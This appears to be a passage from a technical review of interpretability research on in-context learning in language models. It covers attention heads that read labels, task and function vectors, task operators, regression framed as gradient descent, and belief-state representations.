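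The other models differ more here than in the rest of the circuit. Llama still gives a label on 67 per cent of prompts without repeats, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen. In SmolLM3, ablating the repeat-detecting heads raised the score by 0.90 nats instead of lowering it, perhaps because those heads carry other information too. But adding the signal itself raised the score in all three models.

### Heads that work against the latest label

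Models attend more strongly to labels near the end of the prompt. Unless corrected, this bias would make the answer depend on the order of the examples, and such errors do occur. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) examined cases where models failed to use a pairing given in the prompt. In 72.7 per cent of these failures, the model had copied the most recent item. In none of them had the model given the answer it had stored in training.

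In Qwen, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 do the opposite and lower the score of the label that came last. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Ablating all 24 raised the average score by 1.39 nats, to nearly three times its normal value, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But without the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last, so the higher average is not an improvement in every respect. The correction is imperfect even in the intact model, where reordering twelve examples left the average score the same but changed the score by more than 1 nat on half of the prompts.

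Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a related weakness when models had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of made-up words. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, even though the correct examples outnumbered it, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. When Qwen3-4B switched to a wrong answer on the arithmetic task, it gave the answer implied by the wrong example 81 per cent of the time.

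Gao and Gao expected that training on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, because a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. They trained one copy of Qwen on prompts with many examples and another on prompts with few. After training, the brakes were about equally strong in both copies, and the readers had become about three times as important in both.

### Why so many heads share the work

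Ablating twenty readers together lowered Qwen's score by 0.74 nats, but ablating any one of them alone lowered it by at most 0.09. Kim likewise found no head that accounted for more than 4.17 per cent of in-context learning. Individual readers attend more to labels of the right class, so Gao and Gao conclude that a single head can tell the classes apart. They argue that the limit is how strongly each head can affect the output. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the score, so a lead of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads if it comes from direct contributions.

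This explains why one head is not enough, but not why there are ninety readers. If output strength were the only limit, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao tested this by keeping three readers and ablating the other seventeen, which lowered the score by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the three remaining outputs by four recovered only about half of that loss, so the other heads must have carried information that these three lacked. Ablating the seven late heads with the largest direct effects also had less effect than predicted. The score fell by 0.16 nats rather than 0.3 to 0.5, with an interval wide enough to include no effect.

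The readers bring the matching labels to the final arrow, but they don't produce most of the answer directly. Heads and feed-forward blocks in the last six layers turn much of this label information into scores for the next token. When Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the classes reversed, they reproduced about 60 per cent of the change in the answer.

To test whether the heads they had found were sufficient, Gao and Gao kept 79 of them active at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a comparable prompt. About 60 per cent of the score remained, whereas keeping random heads preserved little or nothing. The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing outputs. When they used averages from ordinary text instead, an earlier version of the set did no better than random heads. Because every position before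 the final arrow ran as usual, the test covers how the model reads the labels but not how it stores the classes.

### Meaningful labels, other sizes and a model trained from scratch

The same heads perform the lookup when the classes are ordinary concepts, such as animals and food, and the labels are still arbitrary. When the labels are "animal" and "food", the model can also use the meanings of these words. Gao and Gao separated the effect of the examples from the effect of word meaning by running each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. Across four such concepts, Qwen's average score was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. If the two effects add, half the sum of these scores, 2.87 nats, comes from the examples, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, comes from the meaning of the words.

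For meaningful labels, Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to their set for Qwen, bringing it to 189. With only these heads active at the final arrow, the part of the score that comes from the examples stayed within its normal range. The part that comes from word meaning depends largely on feed-forward blocks outside the circuit.

Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had the readers, the brakes and the repeat signal. Across that range, the influence of the examples grew from 1.07 to 3.90 nats, while the influence of word meaning grew only from 1.10 to 2.85. Larger models therefore followed swapped labels better without needing a new component. Gao and Gao had predicted that the brakes' total effect would keep rising with size, but it peaked at 4 billion parameters. In an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, both influences were about two and a half times as large as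 in the original model, and their ratio was almost the same.

Gao and Gao also trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three tokens that shared one hidden class, and the labels were new for every prompt. The model learned to store classes at the label tokens and look them up, but it did not develop a repeat signal in any of six training runs. Looking up a label always gave the right answer in that training data, so training never rewarded holding back. They then changed the data so that the right answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed the signal, though steering it worked only partly and its effects varied between runs.

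These experiments used short sentences, mostly two classes and single-token labels, and at most twelve examples, except in the failed test with eighteen. Gao and Gao did not test whether the circuit also handles long tasks, instructions or many classes.

### What invented labels prove

The pairing of complaints with "bar" must come from the prompt, so the readers do more than retrieve a stored task. But Gao and Gao found no step where the model learns what makes a sentence a complaint. The model computes the class with its weights and passes it to the label tokens, so only the pairing of class and label is new.

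Some classes were less familiar than complaints. In one set of prompts, each line consisted of three nonsense words, which ended in "-om" for one label and "-ak" for the other. The training text is unlikely to have included this task, though the model still needs some representation of how words end. This fits the view of Li and colleagues that models combine skills they already have.

Besides helping with the labels, the examples may help the models encode the sentences. Cho and colleagues compared the models' internal encodings of sentences with those of a separate model built to encode sentences. Without examples, sentences to which the language model assigned a low probability had worse encodings, as one would expect if the encoding depends on training. With eight examples in the prompt, this disadvantage disappeared.

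However, examples did not help with every class. When the label depended on whether a word had an even number of letters, on its third letter or on a rule about digits, Gao and Gao's models never learned the pairing, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. A linear probe could not find these classes at the arrow in any layer either. When Gao and Gao added a direction for the missing class by hand at both the label tokens and the new line, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Adding it in only one of the two places had little effect.

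## Task vectors: summarising the context in one state

The readers that Gao and Gao found go back to the labels in the prompt for every answer. A model could also condense the examples into one description of the task and work from that alone. In 2023, two research groups found such descriptions in language models. When they took a single vector from prompts with examples and inserted it into a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task.

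### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right answer is "Yellow". They proposed that the first layers turn the examples into a vector $\theta$, and that the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the new word. With $T$ for the whole model, $S$ for the examples and $x$ for the new word, this means

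$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the first layers and $f$ for the rest. An ordinary run can't confirm this, because the final arrow can attend to the examples and to "Corn" in every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore separated the two steps. They first replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and put the saved vector in place of the arrow's own state at the same layer. The later layers now had no examples to attend to. The vector came from a run that did not contain "Corn", so it could not simply have carried the answer.

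Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the models' accuracy with examples in the prompt, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the vector. The tasks were simple and had single-token answers, such as plurals, translations and capitals. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model gave the first item in 78 per cent of cases.

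In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues began with a similar test. They averaged the state at the last token over many prompts for one task, then added the average to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adding the average for antonyms at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. To find a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

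They scored each head on prompts with shuffled labels, where the examples no longer showed the task. In such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, they replaced the output of one head $a$ with its average $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ over intact prompts for task $t$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

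CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the head's overall score. The function vector for a task is then the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, a set $A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

For GPT-J, the set contained 10 of its 448 heads. Adding the function vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, while adding the average of the whole state gave 9.5 per cent. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that each model answered correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores.

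The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J supplied an antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent with it. Adding a function vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation in later layers instead of contributing the answer directly. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models (2025)* reports that effective function vectors tend to occur only at tokens, such as a colon, that come just before an answer.

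For tasks such as naming capitals, these results are good evidence of task retrieval. A vector averaged over many prompts can't store the capital of every country, so the answers have to come from the model's weights.

Other tasks need more than stored facts. In Wessel's patterns of arbitrary tokens, the answer is one of the tokens in the unfinished pattern, so an inserted vector can at most specify which position to copy from. Inserting a vector worked for both ABA and ABB, raising accuracy on ABB from 11 to 89 per cent. Wessel also ablated the symbolic induction heads, which normally work out the role of the next token. With the vector inserted, accuracy stayed at 89 per cent for ABB but fell from 86 to 65 per cent for ABA, so the vector replaced those heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA.

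### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Few-shot performance could be improved both by induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and by function-vector heads, which carry a description of the task. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its prefix matching on repeated random sequences, and for function vectors by the method of Todd and colleagues.

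They then took the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating a larger group of induction heads therefore removes many function-vector heads too.

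To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect.

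The results were the opposite for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers in few-shot tasks, but induction heads only for their attention pattern. We should therefore expect the function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result for induction heads is more informative, since it shows that large models can lose many of them and still do these tasks reasonably well.

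The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads may also depend on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers more than once. Both of the latter models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. For tokens late in a text, ablating induction heads eventually harmed them more than ablating function-vector heads did.

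Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

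Yin and Steinhardt suggest two possible explanations. Induction may be a simple mechanism that helps the model find a better one and then becomes less important. Or the same heads may perform both induction and the function-vector role, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores also does a lot of damage. But it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The results of Şahin and colleagues, who trained a model with less copying, also count against the idea that induction is a necessary stage.

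Heads related to the same task can also have opposing effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7". Among the heads whose output depended on the example labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In the smallest model, on one set of rules, ablating the supporting heads lowered the score for the right label by 0.25 nats, while ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29 nats. Ablating both groups together barely changed the score, so that test alone would have made the heads seem irrelevant.

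Setting the suppressing heads to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Before this change, the models were poor at the tasks. The smallest scored 54.6 per cent on the rules just mentioned, where guessing between the labels gives about 50. In the smallest model, the same group of heads supported the right answer when the task was to name antonyms, so the heads were not harmful in general.

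### What one task vector contains

Researchers can show that a vector selects a task in a pretrained model, but it is hard to tell exactly what the vector contains. Gibson and colleagues could find out in their small Markov-chain models because they knew every chain in the training data.

In the models that had memorised these chains, the first attention head again brings each state together with the one before it. The first feed-forward block turns each such pair into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention head averages these vectors over the sequence. The second feed-forward block combines the average with the current state $s_n$ and predicts the next one:

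$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $\psi$ is the decoding step and $\hat{\pi}_n$ holds the predicted probabilities.

For example, suppose the training data contain two chains, each with states A and B. One repeats the current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. Let $\lambda$ be +1 for a repeat (AA or BB) and −1 for a change (AB or BA). After eight repeats and two changes, the average of $\lambda$ is 0.6, which clearly indicates the repeating chain. The decoder should then give the current state, whether A or B, a probability of 0.9 of coming next. It uses the average to identify the chain and the current state to find the right row of that chain's transition table.

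The encoding has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ were just the sum of one number for the first state of a pair and another for the second, its average would depend only on how often A and B occur. Both chains visit A and B equally often, so the average would be the same for both. An attention head can only compute weighted sums of values, so the circuit needs a feed-forward block before the averaging.

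### Patching in another chain

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by patching the second attention head's output. They took a model trained on 128 chains, ran it on sequences from one chain, and saved the task vector at every position. They then inserted these vectors while the model read sequences from a different chain. In the two-state example, this would mean taking an average of −0.6 from a sequence with many changes and inserting it while the model reads a sequence with many repeats. If the current state is A, the model should now predict B.

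The full model behaved in this way. Gibson and colleagues compared its predictions with those of memorising predictors that took the chain from one sequence and the current state from either the same sequence or the other one. After the patch, the model's predictions best matched those of the predictor that combined the chain from the inserted vector with the current state of the sequence the model was processing. The patch therefore did more than copy a finished prediction from the first run, which would have fitted the current state from that run instead.

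The patching result still leaves two possibilities for what the vector holds. In the two-state example, an average of 0.6 after ten pairs can be read as an observed statistic, namely that 80 per cent of the pairs were repeats. It can also be read as the odds between the stored chains. Each repeat multiplies the odds in favour of the repeating chain by 9 and each change divides them by 9, so six more repeats than changes give odds of $9^6$, or about 530,000 to 1.

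With ten states and many chains, the two kinds of information are no longer the same. The observed statistics are the frequencies of 100 possible pairs, while the posterior has one probability for each stored chain. Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to identify the chain from the task vector and another to recover the pair frequencies. As the section on probes explained, a decoder may be able to recover much of one kind of information from a vector that holds the other, so the raw scores alone are weak evidence of which kind the task vector holds.

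They therefore built two comparison vectors for each decoder. One came from a simple network trained specifically to supply the information that the decoder was after. The other came from a network trained to supply the other kind of information. The researchers placed the transformer's decoding loss on a scale between the two:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{L_{\text{transformer}} - L_{\text{same purpose}}}{L_{\text{other purpose}} - L_{\text{same purpose}}}$$

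A value of 0 means the transformer's task vector is as good as one made for the purpose, and 1 means it is no better than one made for the other purpose.

The value was above 1 for the pair frequencies at every vector size and number of chains that Gibson and colleagues tested. It was below 1 for the identity of the chain when the number of chains was small enough for the size of the vector. They conclude that the vector represents the probability of each stored chain, not the statistics of the sequence. The evidence is clearest with few chains. With more chains, the vector did not pass the test for either kind of information, though linear decoders might miss information that the feed-forward block can use.

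The task vectors also became more specific during training. Vectors from the same chain gradually clustered together, apart from those of other chains, and the estimated amount of information they contained about which chain had produced the sequence rose towards the maximum, which would be 7 bits for 128 chains.

### Why a task vector does not prove memorisation

In the two-state example, a different decoder could use the same average to generalise. It could convert 0.6 back into the observed share of repeats, 80 per cent, and predict a repeat with that probability, instead of choosing between the two stored chains. This would also work for a chain that repeats its state 70 or 80 per cent of the time, even if the training data contained no such chain.

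Gibson and colleagues found that a trained network can summarise its context in one state. They built a smaller model that only encodes, averages and decodes, so it could not form an induction head. When they trained it on few chains, it did better on those chains than the ideal generalising predictor, but did poorly on new ones. When they trained it on many chains and gave the task vector about 100 dimensions or more, enough for every pair of states, its loss approached that of the generalising predictor on both the training chains and new ones.

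When trained on few chains, the model memorised them even if its task vector had room for a full table of transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of chains in the full transformer when they gave it a residual stream of about 100 dimensions and forced its second attention head to average over the whole sequence.

A successful patch between two familiar tasks would look the same whether the model retrieves a learned task or infers a rule from the prompt. To distinguish the two, researchers need to test the model on tasks that were not in its training data or decode what the vector holds. Nobody has a full list of the training tasks for a pretrained language model, so a function vector in such a model is compatible with both explanations. The argument for retrieval depends on the kind of task, for instance one whose answers are facts that the prompt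 doesn't contain.

### How examples combine in language models

Language models also seem to build their task vectors by adding up contributions from separate examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector for each example by letting the final token attend only to that example and the new word. They then approximated the function vector $v$ of the whole prompt as a weighted sum of these vectors:

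$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fitted one weight for each position in the prompt and used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. The average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real function vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the weighted sum into prompts without examples also restored most of the accuracy the real vector gave.

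The language models gave some examples more weight than others, whereas Gibson and colleagues' circuit averages fairly evenly. On ordinary prompts, the models mainly gave more weight to the latest examples. Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, such as a pair that fits both a rule for changing letters and a rule for leaving them alone. In these prompts, the function-vector heads attended more to the examples that fitted only one rule.

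This preference was weaker but still present when the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another. It disappeared when they replaced the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones. The preference is a useful step beyond simple averaging, because weighting examples by how informative they are requires some information about which rules are possible.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

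A sum of examples may also lose information. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted task vector acts like a single example made by mixing the real ones. They derived this for a simplified transformer without a softmax, trained on linear regression. In that model, inserting a task vector worked about as well as giving one example.

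If the model has only one example to go on, it can learn only a very limited kind of mapping, a matrix of rank one. Whatever the input, the output of such a matrix lies along a single line. Suppose a matrix $W$ of this kind has to turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ back into $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of $W$, so they lie on the same line and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

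so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings that such a matrix can represent are leaving a vector unchanged and reversing its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B by combining tasks with their opposites. With ten examples in the prompt, the model was 100 per cent accurate at changing lowercase letters to capitals, changing capitals to lowercase, and switching the case of whichever kind of letter it was given. With a task vector, it was 91 and 99 per cent accurate on the separate tasks but only 55 per cent accurate on the combined one. On the combined task, it usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case.

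Copying and antonyms were exceptions, with task-vector accuracies of 98 and 73 per cent. This fits the prediction if antonyms are roughly opposite vectors. The proof doesn't strictly apply to a language model, whose later layers are nonlinear and can do more with a vector than multiply it by a matrix. Some of the combined tasks were hard even with examples in the prompt. On translation between English and French in both directions, the model scored 54 per cent with examples and 35 per cent with the vector.

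### From an added vector to an operator

A vector added in the same way to every input can specify the task, but it can't adjust to each input by itself. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replace the vector with what they call a task operator, a change to the outputs of the attention heads.

Their starting point is that an attention head divides its attention between the examples and the rest of the prompt. Let $u$ be the head's normal output, and let $u'$ be what its output would be if it could not attend to the examples. Then

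$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that falls outside the examples, and $b$ is the sum of the values from the examples, each multiplied by its attention weight. If a head puts 60 per cent of its attention on the examples, $w$ is 0.4. The head keeps 40 per cent of what it would have returned without examples and adds what it took from them.

This formula follows from the definition of attention and is exact for any prompt, so it is not evidence of how a model learns from examples. Researchers can reuse $w$ and $b$ only if they stay similar enough from one input to the next, which has to be tested by experiment. Xiong and colleagues measured both on prompts with eight examples and averaged them over 32 questions, separately for each head and each kind of position. They then removed the examples and applied the averages to new questions. These averages are fixed, but the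 change to a head's output still depends on the input, because $w$ multiplies $u'$.

The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-8B in per cent. Grade-school maths refers to the GSM8K dataset, on which the model reasons in steps before answering:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
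| Capital letters | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Grade-school maths | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |

The fixed vectors did well on capital letters but poorly on reversing a sequence, where every part of the answer depends on the details of the input. In the other three models, neither kind of vector scored above 7 per cent on reversal, while the operator scored between 31 and 52 per cent. When examples in the prompt didn't help a model, the operator usually didn't help either. On a set of harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.6 per cent without examples, 28.8 per cent with them and 25.4 per cent with the operator. This suggests that the operator reproduces the effect of the examples rather than improving performance in general.

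It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the dependence on the input. Task vectors and function vectors act at one position in the prompt, while the operator acts at all of them, including the answer tokens as the model writes them. In Qwen3-4B, the operator scored 39.1 per cent on reversal when it acted everywhere, but 7.8 per cent when Xiong and colleagues limited it to the fixed wording around the question. A large part of its advantage on this task must therefore come from acting at more positions.

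Xiong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the operator separately at the fixed wording, refitting each one. With only the scaling or only the added term, accuracy fell to zero on translation, capital letters and the other tasks that don't require reasoning. They infer that an added term is not sufficient. But the same model scored 94.5 per cent on capital letters with a function vector, which is also just an added term. The operator's two parts evidently depend on each other, though a single well-chosen vector can be enough for a simple task.

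## Estimating a hidden rule or state along the sequence

A task vector can specify which task a model's later layers should perform. In linear regression, the hidden rule is a set of numbers that could take any value, so the model has to estimate them. Each new example can improve the estimate. Other sequences come from a source whose hidden state keeps changing, so the model has to revise its estimate after every symbol. In both cases, researchers can calculate the ideal estimate and look for it inside the model.

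### Regression by gradient descent

The usual regression test comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). It resembles the one Raventós and colleagues used, but each input $x$ has 20 numbers, the outputs $y = w^{\top}x$ contain no noise, and the hidden weights $w$ are new in every prompt. The best possible method is least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

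Another way to find the weights is gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It starts with a guess and moves it in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If $x$ is a single number and there are $N$ examples, one step changes the guess $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Starting from $w = 0$, the prediction for a new input $x$ after one step is

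$$\hat{y} = \Delta w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x)$$

Attention without the softmax computes a sum of the same form, since it weights each value by the dot product of its key and the query. A single layer therefore computes this prediction exactly if the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is the new $x$. The layer's output matrix can include the factor $\eta/N$.

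For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and a new input of 3. With $\eta = 0.2$, a step of gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$ and predicts 3. In the attention layer, the query times the keys gives 3 and 6. Multiplying these by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, and a tenth of their sum is also 3.

The right answer is 6, so the model needs more steps. A second layer can take another step if the first layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each $y$. This leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. The second layer then adds $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2) = 0.5$ to the weight, which raises the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

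Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) and tested whether training leads to it. They trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, using new hidden weights each time. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, even on inputs of a different size from those in training, and its predictions were almost identical. They then mixed the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for differences in scale that don't affect the output, and the loss stayed the same. This is better evidence than similar predictions alone, since a mixture of two networks that work differently would probably perform badly.

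Around the same time, Akyürek and colleagues proposed a more complicated construction in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), in which several layers together perform one gradient step. They found that trained transformers performed as well as models fitted by gradient descent. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether training produces the constructed weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes between whether a transformer can run an algorithm given the right weights and whether training finds those weights.

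Researchers also disagree about which algorithm deeper models learn. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper models did better than plain gradient descent because they corrected for curvature, which is how sharply the error rises in each direction. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which relies on curvature throughout, rather than gradient descent. In the example above, the average of $x_i y_i$ is 5 and the average of $x_i^2$, which measures the curvature, is 2.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the right weight, 2, in one step.

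The evidence is weaker still for pretrained language models. The same paper cites experiments in which models with examples in the prompt behaved like models fine-tuned on those examples. But it also cites work by Shen and colleagues, who argue that real language models do not learn in context by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their own results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

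### Context as a change in the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a more general connection, which also holds for attention with a softmax. Let $a$ be the attention output at the new token when the prompt has no examples, and $a + \delta$ the output when it has them. The feed-forward block then multiplies this output by a matrix $W$. Leaving out the examples but adding the following matrix to $W$ has the same effect as including them:

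$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

Since $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = W(a + \delta)$. The weight change $\Delta W$ has rank one. A transformer with a residual stream also needs a change to one of its added vectors. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, using the changed weights instead of the examples altered the outputs by only about a millionth.

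Dherin and colleagues show that, for a linear attention layer with suitable weights, this change amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples. In a trained transformer, they compared the implied changes with those from fine-tuning the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

But the equation doesn't identify what the model stores. It holds for any prompt and any weights, even in an untrained model that can't learn from its context. In this respect, it resembles the patches that succeed in any transformer. The model never computes $\Delta W$, which also depends on the new token and so differs for each question. The resemblance to gradient descent is also unsurprising by itself because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, one can write any series of added changes as gradient descent on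 some suitably chosen loss. Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative because fine-tuning uses the actual prediction error as its loss.

The same ambiguity arises in the small regression example, where three models can store different information and all predict 3. A transformer can keep the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) in its cache and compute the prediction without representing the estimated weight, 1. A recurrent layer can keep only the running sum of $x_i y_i$, which is 10. A third model could compute the weight and discard everything else.

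### Updating a belief about a hidden state

The weights in a regression prompt stay the same for every pair. Suppose instead that a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches, then emits a symbol that matches the resulting state with probability 0.8. This is called a hidden Markov model. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can calculate the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

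Before the first symbol, the probability of state A is 0.5. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

The source may then switch, so before the second symbol the probability falls to $0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the second symbol is also A, it rises to

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

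If the second symbol is B, the probability of state A falls to 0.42. The same two symbols in the opposite order give 0.58, so counting the symbols is not enough. In general, the update has two steps. If $p_{rs}$ is the probability of moving from state $r$ to state $s$, and $e_s$ is the probability that state $s$ emits the symbol just seen, they are

$$\tilde{b}_s = \sum_{r} b_r\,p_{rs}, \qquad b'_s = \frac{\tilde{b}_s\,e_s}{\sum_{r} \tilde{b}_r\,e_r}$$

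where $b$ is the old belief state, $\tilde{b}$ allows for a possible switch (0.74 in the example), and $b'$ also takes the new symbol into account (0.92).

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in a transformer trained on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the ideal belief states, and the projected points closely reproduced the fractal.

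They tested whether the linear map itself could have produced the pattern. The pattern appeared gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. It was still there when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the projected points collapsed towards the centre of the triangle.

The probe might still have found only the next-token probabilities, which the model has to compute anyway. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the model must retain it to predict the third. Across pairs of belief states, distances in the model's representation matched the ideal distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1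 would be a perfect linear fit. They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. No single layer contained the full pattern, so the researchers had to combine the residual streams of all layers to recover it.

The result shows what a model can track as it processes a sequence, but it does not show a model learning a new rule. Each model was trained on only one process, so its weights could store the transition probabilities, and only the current belief had to come from the context. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model used the belief states they decoded.

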